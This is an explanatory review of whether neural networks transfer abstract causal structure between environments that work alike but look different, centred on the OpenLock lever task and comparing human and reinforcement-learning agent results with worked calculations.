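# Do neural networks learn abstract representations that transfer between environments that work alike but look different?

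## What does it mean for two environments to work alike but look different?

In transfer learning, a machine learning system applies what it learned in one task to another. Sometimes the new environment follows the same rules as the old one but looks different or has its parts in different places. People usually cope with such changes, as when they cook in an unfamiliar kitchen or drive a rented car. Researchers disagree about whether artificial neural networks can do the same, partly because they are imprecise about what "the same rules" means and what would count as evidence.

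### Networks, agents and policies

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and sends the results on. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the final output by some measure. The numbers that a middle layer produces for an input, called activations, are the network's internal representation of that input. If a grey lever and a green lever produce the same activations at some layer, every later layer will treat them alike.

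In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. A memoryless policy uses only the present observation. Other policies use the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this lets a policy adapt to its environment while its weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning does change the weights, since it takes a network trained in one environment and trains it further in a new one.

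### A definition of shared mechanism

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s'|s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s' after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). The transition rule and the reward together are the environment's mechanism.

This description leaves out how the environment looks. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, added that part with the "block" MDP. Here the state is hidden, and the learner receives an observation o, such as an image, which a rendering rule q(o|s) generates from the state. The key assumption is that no observation can come from two different states. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state, and there exists a perfect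 decoder d from observations back to states. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) spells out what follows for a learner that sees only observations:

Pr(o'|o, a) = P(d(o')|d(o), a) × q(o'|d(o'))

In words, the next observation comes from decoding the present one into a hidden state, applying the hidden rule, and rendering the result. Du and colleagues left reward out of the definition because they were studying exploration. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) included it and considered families of environments that share hidden states, transitions and rewards but differ in their rendering rules. One of its examples is a dishwashing robot in a kitchen with new wallpaper, which changes what the robot sees but not how it should wash the dishes.

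Sometimes the names of states and actions change too. A game of tic-tac-toe on a board turned by 90 degrees is the same game, though the winning square now has another name. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, give the definition that covers this. Two environments share a mechanism if there is a one-to-one renaming f of the states and, for each state s, a one-to-one renaming g of the actions available there, such that

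P(s'|s, a) = P'(f(s')|f(s), g(a)) and r(s, a) = r'(f(s), g(a))

The optimal policies of the two environments then correspond one to one, so anyone who knows the renaming can turn a solution to the first into a solution to the second.

A learner that keeps a separate table entry for every state gains nothing when two environments work alike, because, as *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the standard tabular description treats matching states as unrelated. A neural network applies the same weights to every input, so it could in principle use the match, but the definition of a match doesn't determine whether it does.

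### Three changes to one room

An agent is in a room with two grey levers, left and right, and a locked door. It can push either lever or the door. The right lever stays locked until the agent pushes the left one, and the door stays locked until the agent pushes the right one. Pushing anything locked changes nothing, and opening the door earns a reward of 1. Each attempt lasts three actions, after which the room resets. Only one of the 27 possible attempts opens the door: left lever, right lever, door.

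If we paint both levers green and tilt the camera, only the environment's appearance changes. The rendering rule q is new, but P, r, and the states and actions stay the same, so the old sequence still works. The agent only needs a representation that encodes the green picture of each state as it encoded the grey one. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that if a representation maps each observation to the state behind it, any policy that is optimal in the training environments is automatically optimal in the new ones. Zhang and colleagues concede that finding such a representation can become arbitrarily hard when the environments have no observations in common, and they consider only cases where the observations overlap in some structured way.

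**Role assignment.** Two rooms can also differ in which object plays which part. Suppose the room with the grey levers and the old camera angle is rewired so that the right lever must be pushed first. Swapping the names of the two levers makes this room match the original exactly, so the mechanism is the same. The opening image is identical, pixel for pixel, but the correct first action is different. The agent can't tell by looking which lever comes first, so it has to push one and see whether it moves.

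An agent that represents the mechanism and remembers what it has tried will open the door within two attempts, because if the left lever does not move, the right one must come first. An agent that ignores the levers' movements and works through untried sequences in random order needs 14 attempts on average. A memoryless policy cannot detect a failed push, because the picture is the same afterwards as before. Averaged over the two wirings, it can open the door in at most half of its attempts, however long it stays in the room.

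The opening picture now fits two hidden situations, which breaks the block assumption and makes the problem partially observable. Kirk and colleagues handle such cases with a "context", a hidden or visible setting that stays fixed within an episode and varies between episodes. Changes of role are central to OpenLock, a virtual escape room that researchers have used to compare people with reinforcement-learning agents. In *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019) calculate that an ideal agent entering a new OpenLock room with N solutions needs at most N + 1 attempts, one to learn all the levers' roles and one for each solution.

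Rewiring the room so that either lever alone unlocks the door changes how the room works, even though it may look exactly the same. The agent can now reach the reward in two actions instead of three. Renaming cannot shorten a route, so no renaming will make the two rooms match. The old sequence of left, right, door still works, so an agent that repeats it gives no sign of whether it has registered the change.

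Two environments can also work alike without matching one to one. Suppose the original room gains a third lever that does exactly what the right one does. The extra action makes a one-to-one renaming impossible. A looser relation, the MDP homomorphism, allows several states or actions to map onto one as long as rewards and transitions agree. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives a recent statement of it. Merging "push the right lever" and "push the third lever" into a single abstract action reduces the three-lever room to the two-lever room.

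This is too loose for some purposes. A room where either of two first levers unlocks one last lever reduces to the same two-lever room, so the difference between a one-to-many lock and a many-to-one lock disappears. OpenLock's designers wanted to keep that difference. They call the one-to-many structure common cause and the many-to-one structure common effect, and treat each as a schema, a causal structure stated without naming particular objects. Edmonds and colleagues explain that the agent must therefore find every solution in a room, because a single solution is only a chain of causes.

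### Measuring transfer by behavior

Zero-shot transfer is performance in a new environment before any further training there. It is close to a pure measure of transfer when only appearance changes, but it can understate what the policy has learned when roles change. The memoryless policy in the rewired room opens the door half the time at best, even if its weights encode the lock perfectly. High scores can also be misleading, as in the either-lever room. Many papers report the gap between training and test performance alongside the test score. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone, because a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero.

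A second approach lets the agent continue training and tests whether it learns faster than one starting from scratch. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists several measures: the head start (the "jumpstart"), the time needed to reach a set level of performance, the final level, and the total reward collected during training. These measures can give different results. In *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), none of the four reported transfer runs between video games had a jumpstart, but two collected 1.56 and 1.36 times the total reward of an agent without transfer, while the other two collected 0.38 and 0.36 times as much.

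Most learning curves start at zero in the new environment and don't count the earlier training, so an agent may look quick even if it trained for a very long time beforehand. It may also be quick for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. In OpenLock, the levers that matter are always grey and the decoys are always white. An agent that learned only this colour difference would search every new room more efficiently without having learned anything about how the locks work.

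Where in the task a learner saves attempts can be more informative than how many it saves. Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, gave current language models the full solutions to one OpenLock room and then put them in another with the same structure. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, needed 7.33 attempts on average to find all three solutions, compared with 9.08 without the hint. But the model saved attempts only after finding a first solution for itself, whereas people saved them from the first solution on. Any learner needs some attempts to discover the roles in the new room while finding its first solution, so the model's first-solution figure is hard to interpret without the human comparison.

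Negative transfer occurs when a learner does worse in a new environment than a learner that starts there from scratch. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) describes it as knowledge from earlier tasks impairing performance on the present one. Abstract knowledge can itself cause negative transfer, so negative transfer does not prove that the learner had none. An agent that had correctly learned a one-to-many lock might spend its attempts on a many-to-one lock looking for additional last levers that do not exist, which a novice would have no reason to expect.

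### Looking inside the network

Networks can behave the same way but have learned different things, so researchers also examine their activations. Here they look for an abstract representation, which is an internal encoding of the mechanism that the network can reuse when appearance or role assignment changes.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether the door is unlocked, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs it has not seen, the activations contain that information. This is a weak finding because the network may not use the information, and the probe may have learned one cue for "unlocked" in grey rooms and an unrelated cue in green ones.

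A stricter test is to train the decoder in one condition and apply it in another. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, use the example of berries that are red or blue and come in two shapes. If a network encodes color and shape independently, the four kinds of berry sit at the corners of a rectangle in the space of activations, and a boundary that separates red from blue berries of one shape will also separate those of the other. If each neuron instead responds to a particular combination of color and shape, a decoder trained on both shapes can still tell red from blue, but a decoder trained on only one shape will fail on the other.

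Johnston and Fusi scrambled five underlying variables into a sparse code of nearly 200 dimensions. A linear classifier trained on this code for one half of the range did well on that half but poorly on the other. They then trained a network to perform several yes-or-no classifications at once, using the scrambled code as input. When there were at least as many classifications as variables, a linear classifier trained on the network's representation of one half also did well on the other.

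An important check is to run the same decoding test on the network's input. Suppose a researcher trains a decoder on an agent's activations to predict how many steps remain before the door opens, using only rooms where the left lever comes first, then tests it in rooms where the right lever comes first. Success would be weak evidence that the network learned an encoding that doesn't depend on which lever comes first if a decoder trained on raw pixels could also succeed, which it might do by counting pushed levers. Even if the raw-pixel decoder failed, the result would only show that the activations encode the room's current state. To find the mechanism itself, the researcher would have to decode what a push is about to do, then alter the activations to see whether the agent's choices change with them.

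### The question and two answers to it

A network that has mastered some environments with a common mechanism may have learned an encoding of that mechanism that it can apply when the appearance or the assignment of roles changes, or it may have learned only responses tied to the sights and positions it trained on.

One answer is that networks can learn such encodings through ordinary training, without anyone building them in, if the training places the right demands on them. Johnston and Fusi hold a version of this view for the properties of stimuli. In their simulations, abstraction emerged as a by-product of learning several tasks, and it let the network learn new tasks from few examples.

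The other answer is that this kind of training yields associations, and that transferable causal knowledge needs something more. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dark, Beyond Deep* that causal relations stay true when an object's color, shape or position changes, so an agent that learned them explicitly could use them in new environments. They say that the vast majority of deep reinforcement-learning systems do not learn them. Xiang and colleagues extend the doubt to current language and vision-language models, and conclude that large-scale statistical learning does not produce causal schemas detached from their original setting.

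The first answer is about what networks can learn under suitable conditions, and the second draws mostly on what particular networks failed to do, so the two do not quite contradict each other. They do conflict when Xiang and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of current models, a conclusion based on OpenLock.

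## How does the OpenLock task work, and how well do people transfer on it?

Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) introduced OpenLock in *Human Causal Transfer* to study when people can transfer a causal structure from one situation to another, and whether a reinforcement-learning agent can do the same.

### The room

The screen shows a robot arm surrounded by seven levers and a door. The player clicks to make the arm push a lever outward or pull it inward. All the levers start in the pulled position, and pulling is never necessary. The player isn't told that grey levers belong to the lock and white levers never move. When the door unlocks, a black circle on it disappears, and the player can then click a green button to push the door open.

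Each attempt lasts three actions, and pushing a locked lever wastes one, as in the two-lever room described earlier. Opening the door takes one action, which leaves two for the levers. The player has 30 attempts to find every sequence that opens the door, and a console window shows how many attempts and solutions remain.

In a CC4 room (common cause, four working levers), one grey lever unlocks the other three, and any of those three unlocks the door. Suppose the grey levers are at the top, the left, the lower left and the bottom, and the left one comes first. A player might spend the first attempt like this:

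1. Push the top lever. It doesn't move.
2. Push the left lever. It moves.
3. Push the bottom lever. It moves and the black circle disappears, but no action remains for the door.

The room resets, and a player who knows the schema now knows every lever's role. The three solutions all start with the left lever and end with the door, with the bottom, top, or lower left lever in between.

A CE4 room (common effect, four working levers) can look exactly the same at the start. Now the top, lower-left and bottom levers are all free to move, and pushing any of them unlocks the left lever, which unlocks the door. The first attempt goes differently:

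1. Push the top lever. It moves.
2. Push the bottom lever. It moves, but the black circle stays.
3. Push the lower-left lever. It moves, and the circle still stays.

By elimination, the left lever must come right before the door. The three solutions are top, left, door; bottom, left, door; and lower left, left, door. Rooms with three working levers follow the same two patterns but have only two solutions.

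Between training rooms, the levers change places and roles, but their appearance hardly changes and the schema stays the same. According to the *OpenLock* software documentation, this is meant to test whether a learner can form an abstract representation of the task. The final test goes from three levers to four. No one-to-one renaming turns a three-lever lock into a four-lever lock, so the learner has to extend the schema to the added lever as well as recognize the same mechanism.

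### What an ideal solver needs

A score of, say, 14 attempts is hard to judge without knowing what good play looks like. Edmonds and colleagues' limit of N + 1 attempts for a room with N solutions is four here. The averages below are calculated from the rules of the task and do not appear in the OpenLock papers. They assume a four-lever room and a solver who knows that only pushes matter.

| What the solver knows and does | Attempts to first solution | Attempts to all three |
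|---|---|---|
| Tries pairs of any levers, never repeating a pair | 10.75 | 32.25 |
| Tries pairs of grey levers, never repeating a pair | 3.25 | 9.75 |
| Knows the lock is CC or CE but not which, and learns from what moves | 1.75 | 3.875 |
| Knows which schema it is, and learns from what moves | 1.75 | 3.75 |

Four grey levers make 12 ordered pairs, and three of them open the door in either schema. If a solver tries each of n pairs once in random order and k of them succeed, the first success comes on average at attempt (n + 1)/(k + 1) and the last at k(n + 1)/(k + 1). With n = 12 and k = 3, these averages are 3.25 and 9.75. A solver who doesn't know that the white levers are inactive has 42 pairs to try. That solver would need 32.25 attempts on average to find all three solutions, more than the 30 allowed, and would finish within the limit only about 35% of the time.

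A solver who knows the schema has a one-in-four chance of opening the door on the first attempt. If that attempt starts to fail, the solver can use its remaining actions to test levers, as in the two examples above. It always knows the roles by the end of the first attempt, so it can open the door on the second. On average, finding the first solution therefore takes 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75 attempts, and finding all three takes 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 3.75.

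These numbers are the same for common cause and common effect. An ideal solver gains little from being told which of the two schemas to expect. Even if it starts out thinking them equally likely, it can work out the whole lock during a failed first attempt. The schema stays in doubt only if the first attempt succeeds, because left, bottom, door could be a solution under either schema, and resolving that doubt takes an extra attempt half the time. Knowing the schema in advance saves an eighth of an attempt overall, and none on the first solution. If people gain much more than that from training on the right schema, the schema must be guiding a search that is far from ideal.

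### The 2018 experiment with people

Edmonds and colleagues randomly assigned 240 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to six groups of 40. Two baseline groups went through five four-lever rooms, one group with CC4 locks and the other with CE4 locks. The other four groups trained on six three-lever rooms and then faced one four-lever room. Two of these groups kept the same schema (CC3 to CC4, CE3 to CE4) and two switched (CC3 to CE4, CE3 to CC4). A session took about 17 minutes.

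People improved quickly. The number of attempts fell across the five baseline rooms (F(4,75) = 40.16, p < .001) and the six training rooms (F(5,152) = 56.02, p < .001). Many participants eventually found all the solutions to a three-lever room in two or three attempts, the best possible result. When the researchers fitted an exponential decay to the training data, the median fell faster (0.548) than the mean (0.743), which suggests that a minority of slow learners raised the average.

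This kind of improvement is weak evidence for a schema, because it also reflects general practice. People learn to ignore the white levers, to stop pulling and to keep track of failed combinations.

The comparison between people who kept their schema and people who switched is much better controlled. Both groups had practised on six rooms with the same controls, colours and number of solutions. The CC3 and CE3 groups did about equally well in training (F(1,158) = 0.11), and among people trained on the same schema, those about to keep it and those about to switch did not differ in the last training room. The effects of general practice should therefore cancel out, so any difference in transfer should come from whether the new schema matched the old one.

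People needed fewer attempts when the final room had the same schema as their training rooms (interaction F(1,156) = 24.94, p < .001). In CC4 rooms, people trained on common cause needed fewer attempts than people trained on common effect (t(78) = 2.62, p = .01). In CE4 rooms, people trained on common effect needed fewer, and the difference was larger (t(78) = 4.27, p < .001). The paper's abstract mentions only the common cause benefit, but its results section reports both.

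The paper shows the group averages only in a chart, but the t values imply differences of about 0.59 and 0.95 standard deviations. Xiang and colleagues, who reanalysed the human data in 2026, give standard deviations of nine to ten attempts, so training on the wrong schema probably added five or six attempts in CC4 rooms and about nine in CE4 rooms. These are rough estimates, but they are many times the eighth of an attempt that the same information saves an ideal solver. People seem to rely on the schema to decide what to try next, and to struggle when it misleads them.

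The experiment can't show whether the matched groups gained from their training, the switched groups suffered negative transfer, or both. Finding out would take another group with equal practice on a third kind of lock. In all three cases, people must have carried over something about the order of the lock that did not depend on where the levers were. This could have been a habit such as "keep the first lever and change the second" rather than a causal diagram in the head. But even that habit is a rule about the levers' roles, which a learner that had only memorized positions could not have.

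The researchers excluded 15 of the 255 people who started (about 6%) because they failed to complete a single room within the allotted attempts. This probably has little effect on the comparison between matched and switched groups, since anyone who solved even one training room stayed in. But it makes average human performance look better, which matters when comparing people with machines.

People did not do especially well on the task, even after training. Xiang and colleagues report that people in the baseline condition needed 20.66 attempts on average and that only 65% found all three solutions. After training, the average was 13.85 attempts. A solver who knew that only the grey levers work and never repeated a pair would need 9.75 on average.

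After training, people needed fewer attempts to find the first solution, but Gemini-3-Flash did not. Xiang and colleagues give human averages of 8.97 attempts at baseline and 4.99 after training, but do not say which of the five baseline rooms the first figure comes from. If it was the first room, as a comparison with untrained people would require, the improvement reflects general practice as well as the schema. A solver that never repeats an attempt goes from 10.75 attempts to 3.25 just by learning to ignore white levers, which is nearly twice the reduction people showed and requires no schema. Comparing the matched and switched conditions on the first solution alone could separate the effect of the schema from that of practice, but the 2018 paper reports that comparison only for whole rooms.

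### Why common effect is harder for people

In the final room, CE4 locks took more attempts than CC4 locks overall (F(1,158) = 17.14, p < .001). The difference was barely significant in the last baseline room (t(78) = 2.00, p < .05), and there was none in three-lever rooms. The final-room results make it hard to accept Xiang and colleagues' claim that people show no such asymmetry. They based that claim on baseline averages of 19.4 and 22.0 attempts, which did not differ significantly.

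Three of the 12 pairs work in both cases, and an ideal solver needs the same number of attempts for each, so the lock itself doesn't explain the difference. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the feedback from common cause is easier to use. In a common-cause room, a wrong first push moves nothing, so the player immediately knows it was wrong, and after a right first push any other grey lever will unlock the door. In a common-effect room, most first pushes move something, but the next push may still be wrong. In their later paper, they describe this as a decision tree in which common effect has more paths that look promising and then fail. They had not expected the difference and left this explanation for later work to test.

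### When people miss a shared structure

Participants in OpenLock had good reason to think that one room was relevant to the next, because the screen looked the same, the controls were the same, and the rooms followed each other within minutes. In older research on analogy, people did much worse without such cues.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they add up where they meet. Before seeing the puzzle, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are laid with mines that a large force would set off, so he sends small groups down many roads at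 once.

When participants had the fortress story in front of them and were told to use it, 76% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of those who had read no story. With a less closely matched story about a military parade, 49% found it. People could therefore map soldiers onto rays and a fortress onto a tumour, and they did so more often when the story's structure matched the problem more closely.

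People rarely used the analogy unprompted. In another experiment, participants memorized the fortress story and two unrelated ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then received the ray puzzle. Eleven of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help solved it, compared with only three of the 15 who got no hint. Two of those three said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so forgetting can't explain the gap. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

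Removing the two unrelated stories helped somewhat. With only the fortress story to remember and no hint, 41% solved the puzzle. Gick and Holyoak also tried giving people the puzzle both before and after the story, in case an unsolved problem would make them more alert to a useful story. This didn't help, and 35% found the solution on returning to the puzzle. But Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve insight problems did better on them after coming across a relevant analogy, even though nobody had told them it was relevant. How often people notice a shared structure on their own seems to depend a good deal on the materials and the procedure.

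These experiments separate the ability to apply a known structure to new objects from the ability to recognize that it applies. A transfer score combines the two, but OpenLock mostly measures the first. It also gives people six examples of the same schema in a row, whereas the fortress experiments gave them one. This may matter because, according to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people can form a general rule from several examples, and that rule may transfer better than any single example.

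How well people generalize a structure also depends on what it is made of. In *Space as a scaffold for rotational generalisation of abstract concepts*, participants learned to sort sequences of four stimuli by the pattern of steps between them on a four-by-four grid, such as north-east, west, south-east. The grid was made up of places on a screen for some participants, while for others its two axes were visual features, such as colour and spikiness, or features of sounds. The experiments tested whether participants would put a rotated pattern in the same category as the original.

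Excluding those who answered at random, 35 of 41 people generalized to the turned pattern when the grid was spatial, compared with none of the 38 in the visual version or the 26 in the auditory version. People in the visual and auditory versions had learned to follow one feature and ignore the other, which was enough to get every training item right but didn't work once the pattern turned. Other participants could generalize over sights and sounds after practising the patterns in space and learning which stimulus belonged to which location. People who succeed with levers arranged around a screen therefore might not recognize a common-cause lock made of, say, musical tones.

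## Why did reinforcement-learning agents fail to transfer on OpenLock?

Edmonds and colleagues tested one reinforcement-learning agent on OpenLock in 2018 and a larger set in 2020. Agents trained in three-lever rooms rarely did better in four-lever rooms than agents that started there from scratch, and they often did far worse. The researchers concluded that the agents had not formed an abstract representation of the lock. This is probably true of these agents, but the experiments are weak evidence about neural networks in general.

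### The 2018 agent

Edmonds and colleagues began with a double deep Q-network, or DDQN. A Q-network estimates how much reward will follow each action if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. In symbols, it estimates

Q*(s, a) = max E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow action a in state s, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over all policies. The number γ, here 0.8, makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a fraction of random actions that let it explore. The double version uses one estimator to choose an action and another to value it, which reduces overestimation.

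The agent's input was a list of 16 zeros and ones, not an image of the room: seven for whether each lever was pushed, seven for whether each was grey or white, one for the lock and one for the door. Its network had four layers of 128 units, followed by 15 outputs: 14 for pushing or pulling each of the seven levers and one for the door.

The researchers had trouble finding a reward that worked. Rewarding the agent only the first time it found each solution matched what people learned from the console window, but the agent learned essentially nothing, because the same actions in the same observed state earned a reward once and nothing afterwards, and the agent had no record of what it had already done. The best-performing reward combined a penalty for pushing immovable levers, a small bonus for a correct first action, and a reward for each solution that rose from 60 for the first to 90 for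 the second and 135 for the third.

The agent had 300 attempts per room, ten times as many as people had. It went through the four-lever rooms ten times in both the baseline and transfer conditions, but in the transfer conditions it first went through the three-lever rooms 100 times. When it went through the rooms only once, it did extremely badly in the rooms after the first.

In CC4 rooms, about 30% of the agent's attempts were solutions, whether it had trained on common cause or common effect. In CE4 rooms, 42% were solutions after common-effect training and 16% after common-cause training. The baseline agents got worse with practice, and a growing share of their attempts earned little or no reward.

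People did better when the new room matched their training. The agent also did much better with matched training in CE4 rooms, but not in CC4 rooms. The paper gives no statistical test of the difference, and the researchers interpreted all four conditions as failures of abstraction.

The paper doesn't give chance rates to compare with the 30%, but they can be calculated from the rules of the task. An agent that pressed any of the 15 buttons at random would execute a solution in about 0.09% of its attempts. One that pushed two different grey levers at random and then the door would succeed in 25%, under either schema. So the agent had learned a good deal, but in CC4 rooms it did little better than a policy that used the levers' colours but not their roles. The percentage also counts repeats, so an agent that found one solution and repeated it for 300 attempts would score close to 100%.

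Edmonds and colleagues rely most on the decline in the baseline conditions, arguing that the agent should have improved if it had been learning what the rooms had in common. But an agent that was only memorizing the rooms should also have improved, because the same rooms were repeated ten times. The decline suggests that this agent had trouble learning the task at all, which would hide any ability to abstract. The researchers themselves point out that rewards in OpenLock are sparse, that nearly every exploratory mistake ruins the attempt, and that DDQN was designed to learn one game at a time.

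### The 2020 comparison

In their second study, Edmonds and colleagues tested six algorithms. Two, DQN and a version with prioritized replay, estimate the values of actions, as the 2018 agent did. Three, A2C, TRPO and PPO, adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. TRPO and PPO also limit how far one update can change the policy. The sixth, MAML, is a meta-learning method that trains initial weights so that a few further updates can adapt them to a new task.

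The agents did no meaningful learning under the human procedure, with 30 attempts and a single visit to each room, so the researchers gave them up to 700 attempts per room. Transfer agents went through six three-lever rooms 200 times and then five four-lever rooms 200 times. Agents trained from scratch went through only the four-lever rooms. The networks had the same 16-bit input as in 2018 but only two layers of 128 units.

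Edmonds and colleagues tried six rewards and ran each combination ten times. The reward for new solutions only, which had failed in 2018, now worked best overall. Their supplement gives these averages for it, where 700 is the limit and lower is better:

| Algorithm | CC4 from scratch | CC4 after CC3 | CE4 from scratch | CE4 after CE3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 696.47 | 698.52 | 697.64 | 694.01 |
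| DQN with prioritized replay | 690.93 | 699.92 | 700.00 | 697.56 |
| A2C | 27.23 | 30.27 | 30.05 | 657.16 |
| TRPO | 6.59 | 658.45 | 36.15 | 510.60 |
| PPO | 8.75 | 77.46 | 121.14 | 700.00 |

The averages cover the last 30 rooms of each run, or six passes through the five four-lever rooms, so they measure how well an agent did after long fine-tuning. An abstract representation should help most when the agent first enters a four-lever room, and the averages can't show whether it had a head start at that point.

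The two DQN agents never learned the task, so their results have little bearing on transfer. Their exploration rate fell to 5%. If it stayed there, an agent that knew only one of the three solutions to a CC4 room, and opened the door whenever it was unlocked, would find the other two by chance within 700 attempts in roughly three-quarters of rooms. The DQN agents almost never finished, so they probably hadn't learned even one solution reliably.

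MAML had an advantage over the other algorithms because its meta-training included four-lever rooms as well as three-lever ones. It still averaged 610.8 attempts in CC4 and 363.9 in CE4 during meta-training, and 510.8 and 401.9 when adapting to four-lever rooms. This was better than fine-tuned TRPO, which used the same underlying optimizer, but far worse than TRPO trained from scratch. Edmonds and colleagues infer that even a leading meta-learning method may not form a useful concept of the schema. But MAML had not mastered the rooms it was meta-trained on, so its poor adaptation is ambiguous in the same way as the 2018 baseline's result.

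In the main paper, Edmonds and colleagues report negative transfer for every agent in every condition except A2C in CC4. They conclude that the algorithms "cannot capture the correct abstractions" needed to transfer from three levers to four, and that current model-free methods lack the necessary learning mechanisms. A model-free method learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict their effects. In *Learning How and Why* (2021), Edmonds likewise describes the agents as incapable of learning a generalizable policy, even under favourable training conditions.

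### What the averages conceal

The supplement's two sets of tables for the transfer results disagree. For A2C in CC4, one table gives 30.27 attempts after transfer and the other gives 24.68, compared with 27.23 from scratch. The main paper's only case of positive transfer is therefore slightly negative in the first table and slightly positive in the second. Most of the other discrepancies are small compared with the effects being measured. For example, TRPO's CC4 score after transfer is very poor in both tables, at 658.45 in one and 644.59 in the other.

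The choice of reward matters more. When Edmonds and colleagues rewarded new solutions and penalized pushing immovable levers, PPO needed 7.09 attempts in CC4 from scratch and 7.32 after CC3 training, so the negative transfer almost disappeared. Under another reward, which gave more for new solutions and added bonuses for partly correct sequences, CC3 training reduced A2C's attempts from 490.77 to 59.55. PPO still gained nothing from its earlier training. A2C's improvement contradicts the broad claim that three-lever training was useless or harmful, but it doesn't show that A2C had learned a schema.

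The common-effect results are more consistent. Under all six rewards, A2C, TRPO and PPO did no better in CE4 after training on CE3 than when trained from scratch. Whenever an agent learned CE4 reasonably well from scratch, training it on three levers first made it much worse.

Averages of this kind can also combine two very different sorts of run. PPO's 77.46 attempts in CC4 could mean moderately poor performance throughout, or it could mean that a tenth of the room visits ended at the limit of 700 and the others took 8.3 attempts on average, slightly fewer than the 8.75 from scratch. TRPO's 283.51 attempts in CC4 from scratch, under the reward with which PPO scored 7.09, would fit a mixture in which 40% of visits hit the limit and the rest averaged fewer than six attempts. The tables give no measure of spread, so they can't show whether this happened. If such mixtures are common, the scores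 mostly reflect how often training broke down, and only slightly how well the successful agents understood the room.

The 2020 study also lacked the comparison that was most informative in tests of people. Its tables cover agents that moved from CC3 to CC4 and from CE3 to CE4, but none that switched schema. If agents trained on the other schema had collapsed just as often as those that kept the same one, the schema would be an unlikely cause. More frequent collapses after a switch would mean that the agents must have carried over something about the structure, even though their scores were bad.

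### Learning the rooms by heart

In *Decomposing Human Causal Learning*, Edmonds, Qi and colleagues (2019) explain that the levers change places between rooms so that learners don't fit their understanding to a single room. This works for people, who see each room once, but the 2020 agents saw the same five or six rooms 200 times. Edmonds and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could succeed either by forming an abstract notion of the task or by memorizing all its settings.

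The agents' policies also had no memory within a room. Their input described only the room's current state, so it left out earlier attempts and showed earlier actions in the same attempt only where a lever had moved. As in the rewired two-lever room, the agents therefore could not keep track of failed pushes.

It is possible to calculate how well such a policy can do. If each of k solutions has the same probability p of coming up in an attempt, finding all of them takes

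(1/p) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k)

attempts on average. A policy that knows all three solutions to a room, but can't remember which it has used, does best by choosing evenly among them. It then needs 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5 attempts. With two solutions it needs 3. A policy that only knows that grey levers matter has a one-in-twelve chance of hitting any given solution in a four-lever room, so it needs 22 attempts. In a three-lever room it needs 9. The first two rows below come from this arithmetic, which is not in the OpenLock papers, and the others are scores from the supplement for agents trained from scratch with the reward for new solutions.

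| Policy | Three levers, two solutions | Four levers, three solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Memoryless, knows the room's solutions | 3 | 5.5 |
| Memoryless, knows only that grey levers matter | 9 | 22 |
| TRPO | 3.79 (CC3), 3.56 (CE3) | 6.59 (CC4), 36.15 (CE4) |
| A2C | 12.36 (CC3), 14.97 (CE3) | 27.23 (CC4), 30.05 (CE4) |

TRPO's scores in three-lever rooms and in CC4 are close to the best possible for a memoryless policy that has already learned the solutions. They are far below the 22 attempts that a memoryless policy needs without information about which grey lever comes first. A schema without memory couldn't account for that difference, because it doesn't specify the first lever in a given room. TRPO must have learned the solutions to each room and used the positions of the grey levers to identify the room.

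The only other way the agent could have done this is by updating its weights while it was still in the room, which is unlikely. The training batches held 2,048 items. If these were single actions, as is usual, a successful agent would pass through about a hundred rooms between updates. The score also suggests that no two of the five CC4 rooms had the same grey levers but different first levers, because two such rooms would have raised the best possible average for a fixed memoryless policy to 7.7.

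So a good score from scratch is not evidence of an abstract representation, and neither is PPO's good score after transfer. With five rooms and 200 passes, PPO had ample opportunity to memorize the new answers, regardless of what it had kept from the three-lever rooms.

A2C may have learned a simpler rule, which was to use the colours and mostly ignore which room it was in. That would fit its results in all four conditions, where it needed somewhat more attempts than a policy that pushes grey levers at random. Such a rule would carry over to any room, which could explain why A2C held up best in CC4. It doesn't explain why A2C then collapsed in CE4, and here too the average could have come from a mixture of good and bad runs.

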